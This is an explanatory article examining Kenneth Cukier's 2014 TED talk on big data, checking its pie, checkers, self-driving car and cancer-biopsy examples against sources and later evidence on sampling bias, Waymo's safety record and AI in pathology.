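# Kenneth Cukier's TED talk "Big data is better data" (2014)

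## The talk, its claim about data, and its audience

*Big data is better data* (2014) is a talk of just under sixteen minutes by the journalist Kenneth Cukier, then data editor of The Economist. He gave it in Berlin on June 23, 2014, for TED, an American organization that stages short talks and puts them online for free. Cukier uses the term "big data" loosely, for collections of data large or detailed enough that people can learn things from them that they can't learn from smaller ones. He argued that these collections, and computers that learn from them, would change medicine, transport and office work, and he warned of harm to people's freedom and jobs.

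Cukier gave the talk at TEDSalon Berlin, which TED (2014) describes as its first official event in Germany. The event, themed "Bits of Knowledge," took place in the Admiralspalast, a theater in the former East Berlin. The other speakers included the economist Thomas Piketty and Hubertus Knabe, who spoke about the surveillance state of the Stasi, the East German secret police.

Cukier came to data through technology reporting. According to his literary agents, the Garamond Agency, he worked at the International Herald Tribune in Paris and was technology editor of the Wall Street Journal Asia in Hong Kong. At The Economist he covered technology from London and then reported from Tokyo from 2007 to 2012. In 2013 he and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, published the book *Big Data: A Revolution That Will Transform How We Live, Work, and Think*. Their essay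 *The Rise of Big Data*, drawn from the book, ran in the May/June issue of Foreign Affairs that year. The essay already contains much of the talk, including the car seat example and the fear of policing by prediction, but not the pie example that opens the talk.

### The argument in his order

After the pies, Cukier concedes that his listeners are probably sick of hearing about big data. He then turns to a clay disc that archaeologists found on Crete in 1908 and dated to about 2000 BC. Nobody can read or alter its inscription, and it is heavy and holds little information. By contrast, the files that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency fit on a memory stick the size of a fingernail. Because information is now easy to copy and search, people can also reuse it for purposes nobody had in mind when collecting it.

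Next he asks why there is so much more data than before. Part of his answer is datafication, or recording as data something that no one had recorded that way. He then turns to machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples (its training data) instead of a person writing the rule for it. He illustrates this with a checkers program from the 1950s, self-driving cars, and a study of breast cancer biopsies. He also describes what he calls the "dark sides" of big data. The police may hold people to account for acts they have not committed, and algorithms may do to professionals what the assembly line did to factory workers. He compares big data to fire, a tool that burns people who are careless with it. He ends by asking the audience to pay less attention to the technology in "information technology" and more to the information.

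A car seat provides the easiest example of datafication to understand. Hardly anyone had thought of recording posture before Shigeomi Koshimizu, an engineer in Tokyo, put sensors in a driver's seat. He measured the pressure at 360 points, each on a scale from 0 to 256, which turned a person's sitting posture into a list of 360 numbers. In a trial that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger describe, the system told a handful of people apart with 98 percent accuracy. They distinguish datafication from digitization, which converts existing material such as a book or a film into computer files.

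Koshimizu wanted an antitheft device that would ask a stranger for a password. The trial is weak evidence that such a device would work, because telling five known people apart is much easier than turning away any thief. A 2 percent error rate, if it carried over to daily use, would also mean about fifteen mistakes a year for an owner who starts the car twice a day. In the talk, Cukier imagines the seat in every car in Europe. Pooled data might then reveal the slump that comes five seconds before a crash, and the car could wake its driver. He presents this only as a "maybe," which is fair, since it would require records of crashes as well as posture, and neither he nor the essay mentions a trial of it.

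### One large pie or four small ones

Cukier uses pie sales to illustrate the talk's main claim, that more data lets you see things you could not see before. He tells the audience that apple easily outsells every other frozen 30-centimeter pie, but that it fell to fourth or fifth place when supermarkets started selling 11-centimeter pies. His explanation is that a family has to agree on a large pie and apple is everyone's second favorite, whereas someone buying a small pie can have their first choice.

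For example, in an invented household, Ana likes cherry best, Ben pecan, Carla pumpkin and Dev blueberry, and all four put apple second. If they are buying one large pie and vote between apple and any one of the other flavors, apple wins three to one, because only one person prefers the other flavor. The shop records one sale, an apple pie. Once the shop stocks small pies, each person buys their favorite, and the shop records four sales, none of them apple.

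Both the number of sales and what each sale measures have changed. A large-pie sale measures what a household can agree on, while a small-pie sale measures what one eater wants. Apple's share falls because of this difference, not because there are more sales. If the shop stocked only large pies and recorded the purchases of a million households like this one, apple's share would still be 100 percent. If it stocked small pies and recorded just forty sales from ten such households, apple's share would already be zero.

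The example supports a narrower claim than the one Cukier draws from it. His idea of big data includes detail as well as volume, and one record per eater is more detailed than one per family. But "more" suggests volume, which plays no part in the example.

The story also doesn't quite settle what America's favorite pie is. If a first place in the household earns a pie four points, a second place three, and so on down to nothing for fifth, apple gets twelve points and no other flavor can get more than ten. A bakery that makes only large pies should keep baking apple. Small pies may also have different buyers, many of whom live alone, in which case the two sets of sales don't describe the same families.

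The talk gives no source for the pie story. Cukier supplied one later in *Why Big Data is Better*, a printed version of the talk for the magazine of Wittenberg University in Ohio, where he earned his degree. He credits the story to the economist Walter Oi of the University of Rochester, calls Oi a prankster who liked to invent facts, and adds that the story "may not even be true." Oi died on December 24, 2013, six months before the talk. Two days after his death, Oi's colleague Steven Landsburg told the pie story in an obituary, *Walter Oi, 1929 – 2013*, on the blog The Big Questions. Landsburg also recalled Oi insisting that a 100-pound man and a 300-pound man have exactly the same quantity of blood. Another colleague, Stanley Engerman, gave a version of the pie story in the University of Rochester's *Professor emeritus of economics passes*.

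None of these versions names a shop, a year or a sales figure. The pies are 7 inches (about 18 centimeters) in the versions from Oi's colleagues and the magazine, but 11 centimeters in the talk. The story can be traced no further back than a man known for making things up. It is best treated as a good thought experiment, though the Berlin audience heard it as a fact about supermarkets.

### Size, mess and correlation

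The essay argues more fully than the talk that big data is better data. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger ask for three changes of habit. The first is to stop relying on small samples and use all the available data on a subject, or "n = all." A random sample of several hundred voters can predict how a state will vote, but it fails for small groups. If single Asian American women under 30 with a degree make up half a percent of voters, a poll of 600 will contain about three of them. A full count avoids this problem, though they grant that it is not always possible.

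Their second change is to tolerate errors in individual records when the dataset is vastly larger. IBM's translation software of the 1990s learned from millions of pages of clean Canadian parliamentary transcripts. Google later got better translations by using billions of web pages of uneven quality.

The third is to settle for correlation, meaning that two things tend to occur or to rise and fall together, without asking what causes what. New York City was getting 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings and had 200 inspectors. A team in the mayor's office combined records on all 900,000 buildings, from unpaid taxes to rodent complaints, and looked for factors that correlated with past fires. Inspectors had been ordering people out of buildings on 13 percent of their visits, and with the new ranking they did so on 70 percent. The team didn't need to know why a building was risky,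 because an inspector would go and check. The data also came close to covering every building, so this was something like "n = all."

Their example from medicine, Google Flu Trends, lacked both of those advantages. It used Google searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. Google's researchers compared each of the 50 million most common search terms from 2003 to 2008 with the flu records of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. They kept the 45 terms that together matched those records best. Google's estimates were almost immediate, while the CDC's figures, which come from visits to doctors, arrive a week or two late.

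Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger wrote that the size of the data more than made up for its messiness. They also cautioned that Google seemed to have overestimated flu in December 2012, and that outside influences such as news reports can affect searches. The problem went well beyond that month. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) recall that in February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. They found that Google's estimate had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Even three-week-old CDC figures were a better guide to the current week than Google's estimate.

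Part of the reason is that Google compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points from the CDC. Testing so many terms made it more likely that some would fit by accident. Searches about high school basketball fitted well because the basketball and flu seasons both fall in winter. Google's engineers removed those by hand, but in 2009 the system still missed a flu pandemic that came outside the usual season. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting further searches, which changed what people typed. The search data was still useful when combined with CDC figures. On average, Google's estimates missed the true share of doctor visits by 0.49 percentage points, a model built on older CDC figures by 0.31, and a model that used both by 0.23.

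### Whom the data leave out

People who search for flu differ from those who have it. This is an example of sampling bias, the error that arises when the people or things recorded differ from those one wants to know about. Collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce it. The journalist Tim Harford made this argument against the book three months before the talk, in *Big Data: Are we making a big mistake?* (2014). He describes the US presidential election of 1936, when the magazine The Literary Digest collected 2.4 million postal ballots and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 55 percent to 41. Roosevelt won by 61 to 37. The magazine had taken its addresses from car registrations and telephone directories, so it had mostly written to well-off people. George Gallup predicted the winner correctly with a reported 3,000 interviews.

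Harford doubts that "n = all" often holds for data that companies and cities collect incidentally. For example, Boston's Street Bump app reported a pothole whenever a driver's phone detected a jolt. It could record every bump from every phone that ran it and still miss potholes in poorer districts, where fewer people owned smartphones.

The pandemic later provided an unusually clean test, because surveys could be checked against official counts of vaccinations. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. One recruited through Facebook and got about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses overestimated it by 14 points. The third, by the polling company Ipsos and the news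 site Axios, had about 1,000 responses and was off by 4 points. Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access. The Facebook survey had far too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and its organizers did not correct for education.

The size of the damage follows from a formula that Bradley and colleagues use:

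error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population, n is the number who respond, and ρ is the correlation between being vaccinated and responding to the survey. σ measures how much people differ on the question, and is about 0.5 when half of them are vaccinated. N is about 250 million and n is about 250,000, so the square root is about 32. An error of 0.17 then needs a ρ of only about 0.01, which is too small for anyone to notice. A truly random sample typically misses by σ/√n, which is 0.17 when n is about nine, so for this question the 250,000 responses were about as accurate as a random sample of nine people.

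The same formula shows where Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger are right. When n equals N, the square root is zero and the error disappears, whatever ρ is. The size of a sample matters only as a share of the population, and 250,000 people out of 250 million is only 0.1%.

The people who ran the Facebook survey accept that it overestimated vaccination. But Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argue in *Big data, big problems* that they built it to detect sudden local changes, and that a constant bias cancels out when one week is compared with the next. The bias on vaccination was not constant, growing from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Their argument is stronger for comparisons between states. On March 27, 2021, the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate rather badly, but matching it would still have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. By early May the survey's ranking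 agreed closely with the official one. A small national poll cannot rank fifty states, which is the weakness of samples that the 2013 essay describes.

Whether bigger data is better depends on the question. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar contrast in India. The Facebook survey there, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, while a designed survey about a tenth that size overestimated it by 14. The talk's title is false as a general statement, but it holds when the larger dataset covers nearly everyone or records something the smaller one did not, or when the question concerns groups too small for a sample to reach.

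Cukier did not mention Google Flu Trends or sampling bias in the Berlin talk. His slides for a 2015 lecture at the London School of Economics do include the paper by Lazer and colleagues that criticized Google Flu Trends, just before a slide with the text "n=all."

### How far it traveled

The video reached YouTube on September 23, 2014, according to TheTVDB. An archived copy of TED's page from April 26, 2024 shows 2,009,154 views. The video has subtitles in languages including Japanese, Chinese, Arabic, Italian, Serbian and Swedish. The American public broadcaster NPR built the first part of a radio episode around the talk. *Big Data Revolution* (2016), a page for a repeat on the Chicago station WBEZ, gives the episode's original date as September 9, 2016. New Zealand's public radio carried the episode in January 2017, according to RNZ's *Big Data Revolution* (2017), and NPR (2017) posted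 the segment again that November.

Teachers also used the talk. Mensa for Kids' *Big Data Is Better Data* is a lesson plan with thirteen discussion questions and a link to an apple pie recipe. Its first question treats the pie sales as fact. Saylor Academy's *Big Data is Better* assigns the talk in an online course and also begins with the pie example. Cukier changed some details for American readers of his college magazine. In Berlin he had asked how anyone could have tracked Martin Luther's whereabouts in the 1500s, and in the magazine he replaced Luther with Paul Revere.

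All this is good evidence that a great many people came across the talk, but nobody appears to have measured whether it changed anyone's mind. Any effect would also be hard to separate from that of the book, which makes much the same case and was a bestseller before Cukier gave the talk. The book had sold over a million copies according to INET's *Kenneth Cukier*, a speaker's biography from an economics institute, and over two million according to a later biography, Impact CEE's *Kenneth Cukier*.

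The biographies also now describe the talk as being about AI. Cukier, now deputy executive editor of The Economist, uses the words "artificial intelligence" once in it, to say that machine learning is a branch of the field. He spends about a quarter of the talk on machine learning. His publisher now describes it as a "TED Talk on AI and data" in Penguin's *Kenneth Cukier* and as one "on AI and society" in Penguin's *Framers*. The *Framers* page advertises a later book, which he wrote with Mayer-Schönberger and Francis de Véricourt, on how people reason with mental models. The book's blurb lists the belief "that more data is better" among the things we are always told, and describes it as backwards.

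## From a checkers program to driverless cars

In the Berlin talk, Cukier explains machine learning through Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who wrote a checkers program in the 1950s. At first the program contained only the legal moves, and Samuel always won. He still won after adding a small program that scored the probability that a position would lead to a win. He then left the computer to play itself and collect data, and when he returned, he lost game after game. Cukier describes this approach as telling the computer to "figure it out for itself."

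In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reports much the same outcome. He found that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of machine play. But his account of the tests includes no series of losses to the machine, and his program worked rather differently from the one Cukier describes.

### How the program chose a move

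No computer could play checkers by working through every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond. His program instead looked a few turns ahead, usually at least three, and further when a capture was pending. It then gave each position it reached a score:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

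A feature is a number that describes the position, such as how many more pieces the machine has than its opponent. Its weight sets how much it counts toward the score. The score only ranks positions. Cukier calls it a probability, which is wrong because it can be negative or far above 1.

Suppose there are two features, mobility and center control. Mobility is the number of moves open to the machine minus the number open to its opponent, with an invented weight of 2. Center control is the number of pieces the machine has in the middle of the board minus the number its opponent has there, with a weight of 3. The machine can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each.

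| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Mobility | Center control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | +3 | +2 | 12 |
| A | second | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| B | first | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| B | second | +2 | 0 | 4 |

Move A could lead to the best position in the table, but only if the opponent helps. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the machine, so A is worth −5, B is worth 4, and the program plays B. It repeated this procedure, called minimax, at every level of its look-ahead.

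All of this was in place before the program learned anything.

### Two ways of learning

The simpler method was rote learning, in which the program stored positions from its games along with their scores. A stored score came from searching three turns ahead, so if the position turned up again at the end of another three-turn search, the program was in effect looking six turns ahead. It could then store that deeper score too and repeat the process.

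Samuel recorded about 53,000 positions on tape from self-play, games against people and published games. The program learned to open well and to recognize most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. He rated the program a "rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that a significantly better middle game would require at least 20 times as many positions.

His other method adjusted the weights and stored no positions. Suppose that on its previous turn, the machine in the example had a mobility of +2 and a center control of −1. The program would have scored that position as 2 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 1. Each side then moves once, and the look-ahead in the table gives a score of 4. The program treats the later score as the better estimate because it draws on positions further into the game, so the earlier score was 3 too low. Mobility had raised the earlier score and center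 control had lowered it, so the program should give mobility more weight and center control less. Changing each weight by 1 gives 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4, which matches the later score.

The program actually adjusted its weights less directly. For each feature, it kept a running record of how well the feature's sign agreed with the sign of the error, and it set the weights from those records. But the principle was the same. The program corrected its early estimates using its later ones, so nobody had to tell it which positions were good.

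Samuel mentions in a footnote that a program designed only to make its scores agree with each other could succeed by counting the squares on the board. That number never changes, so the scores would always match but would be worthless. He prevented this by fixing the weight on piece advantage himself. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have steadily improved at "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

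He had the program play itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta's stayed fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get Alpha out of what was probably a dead end. Alpha used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and regularly replaced the least useful ones.

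In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, but its learning was erratic. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at one time or another. Samuel identified several causes and changed the program. One was that the program treated an opponent's blunders as evidence that its own position had been good. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned that the two series aren't strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had disabled the handover of weights to Beta during part of the second. He concluded that this method could produce a better-than-average player.

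### What the computer worked out

The talk is right that the program worked out something Samuel hadn't. He did not know the right weights, or even whether some of the features helped or hurt the player who had them. The computer found usable answers to both questions, which was remarkable for the 1950s.

But Samuel supplied the rules of checkers, the look-ahead, the list of features and the goal. He wanted the program to invent its own features, but found no satisfactory way to do it. Between the two series of tests, he also had to diagnose what was going wrong. "Figure it out for itself" fairly describes how the program found its weights, but it is a poor description of the project as a whole.

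Cukier also conflates the two methods. He says that the computer "collects more data" as it plays itself, which sounds like rote learning. But the middle game improved through the other method, which learned from self-play but discarded the positions and kept only the weights.

Neither method was better at everything. The program that adjusted its weights soon played a good middle game, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel thought that rote learning helped most in situations that called for a highly specialized technique.

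### Who wrote the rules of driving

Cukier goes straight from checkers to self-driving cars. He says these cars exist because engineers stopped trying to explain driving to the computer. Instead, they gave it data from around the vehicle and let it infer that an object is a traffic light, that the light is red, and that red means stop. He grants that cheaper memory, faster processors and better algorithms matter, but says they are not the reason such cars exist.

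Google's cars, the best known at the time, instead relied on detailed maps that Google had made in advance by driving the same streets with sensors. The traffic light is an especially poor example. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (2011), by Nathaniel Fairfield and Chris Urmson of Google, describes mapping more than 4,000 lights, including each light's position and which traffic it controlled. The car could therefore predict where a light should appear in the camera image, and only had to find it there and read its color.

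Machine learning did matter in other parts of the car. Google trained software on examples to tell pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles apart, which is very hard to do with hand-written rules. But the car decided what to do next largely by following code that people had written. Erico Guizzo gives an example in *How Google's Self-Driving Car Works* (2011), an article for IEEE Spectrum. At an intersection the car yielded according to the rules of the road, but if other drivers didn't yield, it edged forward to signal that it was about to go. Urmson told Guizzo that the car could not drive in the real world unless engineers programmed that kind of behavior.

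So in 2014 the claim was about half right. It described how the cars recognized much of their surroundings, but not how they decided what to do.

Cukier's description of driverless cars as learning to drive from data has since become much more accurate. In an "end-to-end" system, a single trained network takes in camera images and sets the car's steering and speed. Tesla moved its city driving software to such a network in early 2024. According to its release notes, the network was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. The London company Wayve also builds its system this way.

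Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, has moved in the same direction but not as far. In December 2025 it described a large trained model that interprets camera, laser and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. The model also produces an explicit list of objects and a layout of the road, and a separate layer checks the proposed path before the car follows it.

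Samuel anticipated this choice. He contrasted his own method, which someone had to reprogram for each new task, with a general-purpose network that would learn from reward and punishment, and he thought practical versions of the network were a long way off. Today's driving systems are closer to the network, but people still choose the examples these systems learn from and decide what counts as good driving, much as Samuel fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term in his checkers program.

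### The safety record

The best evidence that these cars work comes from Waymo, which also has the most to gain from it. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), in Fortune, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. Together, the figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

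The comparison depends on that second number, which is an estimate. Waymo's researchers described their method in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, which Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published in 2025. They took human crash rates from police records for the areas where Waymo operates, counting crashes on surface streets but not freeways, and then raised the rate to allow for unreported injury crashes. This correction is reasonable, but overestimating unreported crashes would make Waymo's cars look safer by comparison than they are. The overestimate would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If human drivers had only half as many injury crashes as the latest figures imply, Waymo's cars would still have had 64 percent fewer.

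TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports some further support from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's own percentage, which covers only crashes with injuries.

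Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the 270 million miles may therefore have been driven with software or vehicles that Waymo no longer uses. He also pointed out that remote staff step in when the cars run into trouble, so the record reflects their work as well as the cars' driving.

### Closed lanes and school buses

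On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

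The company had already tried to fix this problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department had imposed restrictions after cars drove into construction zones in May. In June, after at least 13 such cases, Waymo recalled nearly its whole fleet, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

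Waymo says that none of those 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to its count of injury crashes. A car among road workers is still plainly dangerous, and the ban is compatible with the 82 percent figure because it responds to the risk of future harm. Freeways are also a small part of the record, since Waymo only began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025.

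The two November recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. One is for the closed lanes, and the other, which follows a collision, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car in the collision had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

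Waymo's cars have also had trouble with school buses. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars could pass a stopped bus with its red lights flashing. Federal regulators are now examining whether the fix worked on 2,895 vehicles, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car. That looks bad, but the period since the update is about a year long, and the count alone doesn't show whether incidents became more or less frequent.

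These cases show a difficulty with learning from data. Ordinary traffic supplies millions of similar examples, but closures are uncommon and vary in their cones, signs and layout, so more miles of ordinary driving do little to prepare a car for them. Engineers can collect or simulate the rare cases, but they first have to think of them or wait for them to happen. A human driver who has never seen a particular closure can usually still work out what the cones are for. The cars also share their software, so a single weakness can send three of them into the same construction site.

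Waymo's cars combine trained models with maps and checks that people designed, and public accounts of the recalls don't identify which part failed, so there isn't enough evidence to blame machine learning alone. Hand-written rules also fail in situations their programmers didn't foresee, which is a large part of why engineers turned to data.

According to Rivers, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed lanes as of November 30. In the meantime, a human-written rule keeps its driverless cars off all freeways.

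## Cancer biopsies and the jobs of the people who read them

Cukier uses cancer biopsies twice in the Berlin talk, first as good news and then as a warning. In the first passage, researchers give a computer biopsy data and survival rates, and it identifies the 12 signs that best predict whether breast cells are cancerous. Only nine of these signs were already in the medical literature. About two minutes later, Cukier predicts that software will radically change or eliminate the job of a lab technician who looks at biopsies through a microscope.

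He doesn't name the study. Judging by the details, the closest match is C-Path (Computational Pathologist), which Beck, Sangoi and colleagues presented in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (2011). C-Path learned from breast cancer samples and survival records, and three of the most reliable signs it found were in tissue that standard grading ignores. In the magazine version of the talk, Cukier credits researchers at "Stanford and Harvard," and Andrew Beck, the paper's first author, had moved between the two.

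### How C-Path worked

Pathologists are doctors who examine tissue, often under a microscope, to identify and grade disease. They grade a breast cancer on three features: how much of it still forms tubes, how abnormal its cell nuclei look and how many of its cells are dividing. The scheme dates back to 1928. Doctors use the grade to judge the prognosis, or likely course of the disease. Beck and colleagues wanted a computer to make that judgment from the image, without anyone deciding beforehand which features mattered.

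The researchers began with images of stained tumor tissue from 248 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. Each image showed a disc of tissue 0.6 millimeters across, and most patients had more than one image. Software divided each image into small patches of similar appearance and located the cell nuclei.

The software then had to separate the epithelium, the tissue in which these cancers grow, from the stroma, the supporting tissue around it. The researchers labeled patches by hand in 158 images, and a program learned from those labels to sort the rest. It correctly classified 89 percent of the patches it had not trained on. After separating the tissues, the software took 6,642 measurements per image, such as the size and texture of nuclei and the distances between them.

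The last step was a model that predicted whether a patient would be alive five years after surgery. Like Samuel's checkers program, it added up weighted measurements, but it then converted the total into a probability:

probability of survival = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives a 50 percent chance of survival, and a total of 2 gives 88 percent. The computer calculated the weights that best fitted what had happened to the Dutch patients.

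With 6,642 measurements and only 248 patients, some measurements will match survival by accident, much as searches about high school basketball matched the flu. To reduce this risk, training minimized the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A measurement got a weight of zero and dropped out of the model if including it would have reduced the error by less than it increased the penalty.

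Beck and colleagues also checked the model on patients it had not learned from. They split the Dutch patients into eight groups, trained the model on seven and tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for each group. Then they trained it on all the Dutch patients and tested it on women from Vancouver General Hospital, who were older on the whole and more often had advanced disease. Of the 328 women there for whom they had data, they left out 42 whose images had helped train the program that sorted the patches, leaving 286.

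| Patients | Predicted risk | Number | Alive and still in the study after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | low | 181 | 85% |
| Dutch | high | 67 | 69% |
| Vancouver | low | 223 | 78% |
| Vancouver | high | 63 | 62% |

The gap is about 16 percentage points in both places, and over the whole follow-up it was statistically significant (p = 0.001 in Vancouver). But most of the high-risk women were still alive after five years, so the model was much better at sorting groups by risk than at predicting what would happen to one woman. In Vancouver the score still added information after the researchers adjusted for age, lymph nodes, tumor size and grade, though this result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.039).

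A pathologist who did not know the outcomes also graded the Dutch patients' small discs by the standard scheme, and those grades had no significant association with survival (p = 0.4). Cukier is probably referring to this result when he writes in the magazine that the algorithm "did better than the human pathologists." The algorithm did do better on these samples, but pathologists normally work from whole slides, which show far more of the tumor. The Vancouver patients' original grades came from whole slides and did not significantly predict survival either. Beck and colleagues suggest this may be because many different pathologists assigned them, each working alone.

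### Twelve signs, or eleven

The talk's main mistake is to describe C-Path as a diagnosis, which would determine whether a patient has cancer. Every sample came from a woman who had breast cancer, so the model could not learn what healthy tissue looks like. Beck and colleagues point out that with whole slides, a person or program would first have to find the cancer. The magazine version is closer because it describes the computer as looking for "highly cancerous" cells.

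Cukier's numbers are also off. To find which measurements were reliable, the researchers refitted the model to many random resamples of the Dutch patients and kept the measurements whose weights stayed clearly above or clearly below zero. Eleven passed, eight from the epithelium and three from the stroma. Cukier's three new signs are presumably the three from the stroma, in which case he said nine instead of eight for the rest.

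The other eight signs weren't already known in the medical literature either. Standard grading uses three features, and the strongest correlation between any of those and any of C-Path's eleven measurements was only 0.33. The talk therefore overstates how much was known about the eight. It also slightly understates what was known about the three stromal signs, since one was a rough measure of inflammation, which earlier researchers had already linked to breast cancer.

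The discovery was real. A model using only the three stromal measurements predicted survival among the Vancouver patients about as well as the full model did. This was surprising because pathologists had graded breast cancer by its epithelium alone since the 1920s.

C-Path is an odd example of big data, because 248 patients is a small number. As with the pies, the novelty was the detail of each record. But more data did help. When the researchers trained the patch-sorting program on Dutch images alone, the model's survival predictions in Vancouver were no longer statistically significant. Adding 51 Vancouver images fixed that. More tissue from each patient also helped. The model worked well for Vancouver women with several images but not for those with one (p = 0.50). When it judged two images from the same woman separately, it put them in the same risk group only 69 percent of the time.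 Chance alone would have produced about 66 percent agreement if the model had called images high-risk as often as it did patients.

### AI in the pathology lab

Pathologists now use AI on real patients, and the best recent evidence concerns prostate cancer. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,613 cases at three English hospitals. Pathologists read 1,049 of them using Paige Prostate, a commercial program that marks suspicious areas and suggests a grade.

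In one phase, pathologists at two of the hospitals recorded their own opinion on 386 cases before they saw the program's. After seeing it, they changed 21 diagnoses or grades, or 5.4 percent, and five of the changes could have affected treatment. One patient began monitoring for a tiny cancer that the pathologist had been inclined to call benign. With the program in full use, all three hospitals ordered fewer extra stains, and one of them reported its results 30 hours sooner on average.

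These gains are modest but useful, though they come from a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, and two of the authors work for the company that makes the program. The program was also not ready to work alone. Its grade matched the pathologist's in fewer than two-thirds of the cancers at one hospital and about half at the other, although pathologists also often disagree with one another about these grades.

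*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller Dutch trial that assigned 82 patients to readings with or without the program. The program cut the use of extra stains per detected cancer by 45 percent, which saved work in preparing slides. There was no sign that it saved pathologists time. They took a median of 139 seconds per slide with it and 112 without, and the difference was not significant.

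A person who checks a program's diagnosis can still make errors, because the program influences their judgment. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes an experiment by Kiani and colleagues in which 11 pathologists tried to tell two kinds of liver cancer apart. The program's help multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about four when the program was right, and divided them by about four when it was wrong.

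The strongest evidence that AI can do a large share of the reading comes from radiology. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, in the Clinical Services Journal, reports on a randomized trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women in which AI reduced radiologists' screen-reading work by 44 percent. In an early analysis, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers without more false alarms, and in the years after screening, 12 percent fewer women received a breast cancer diagnosis. With that much less reading to do, a hospital could screen more women or employ fewer radiologists.

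### Diagnosis without a microscope

AI diagnosis has since expanded beyond reading images. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as a simulated panel of experts that updates its theories as results come in. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while general physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80 percent right and the physicians got 47 percent.

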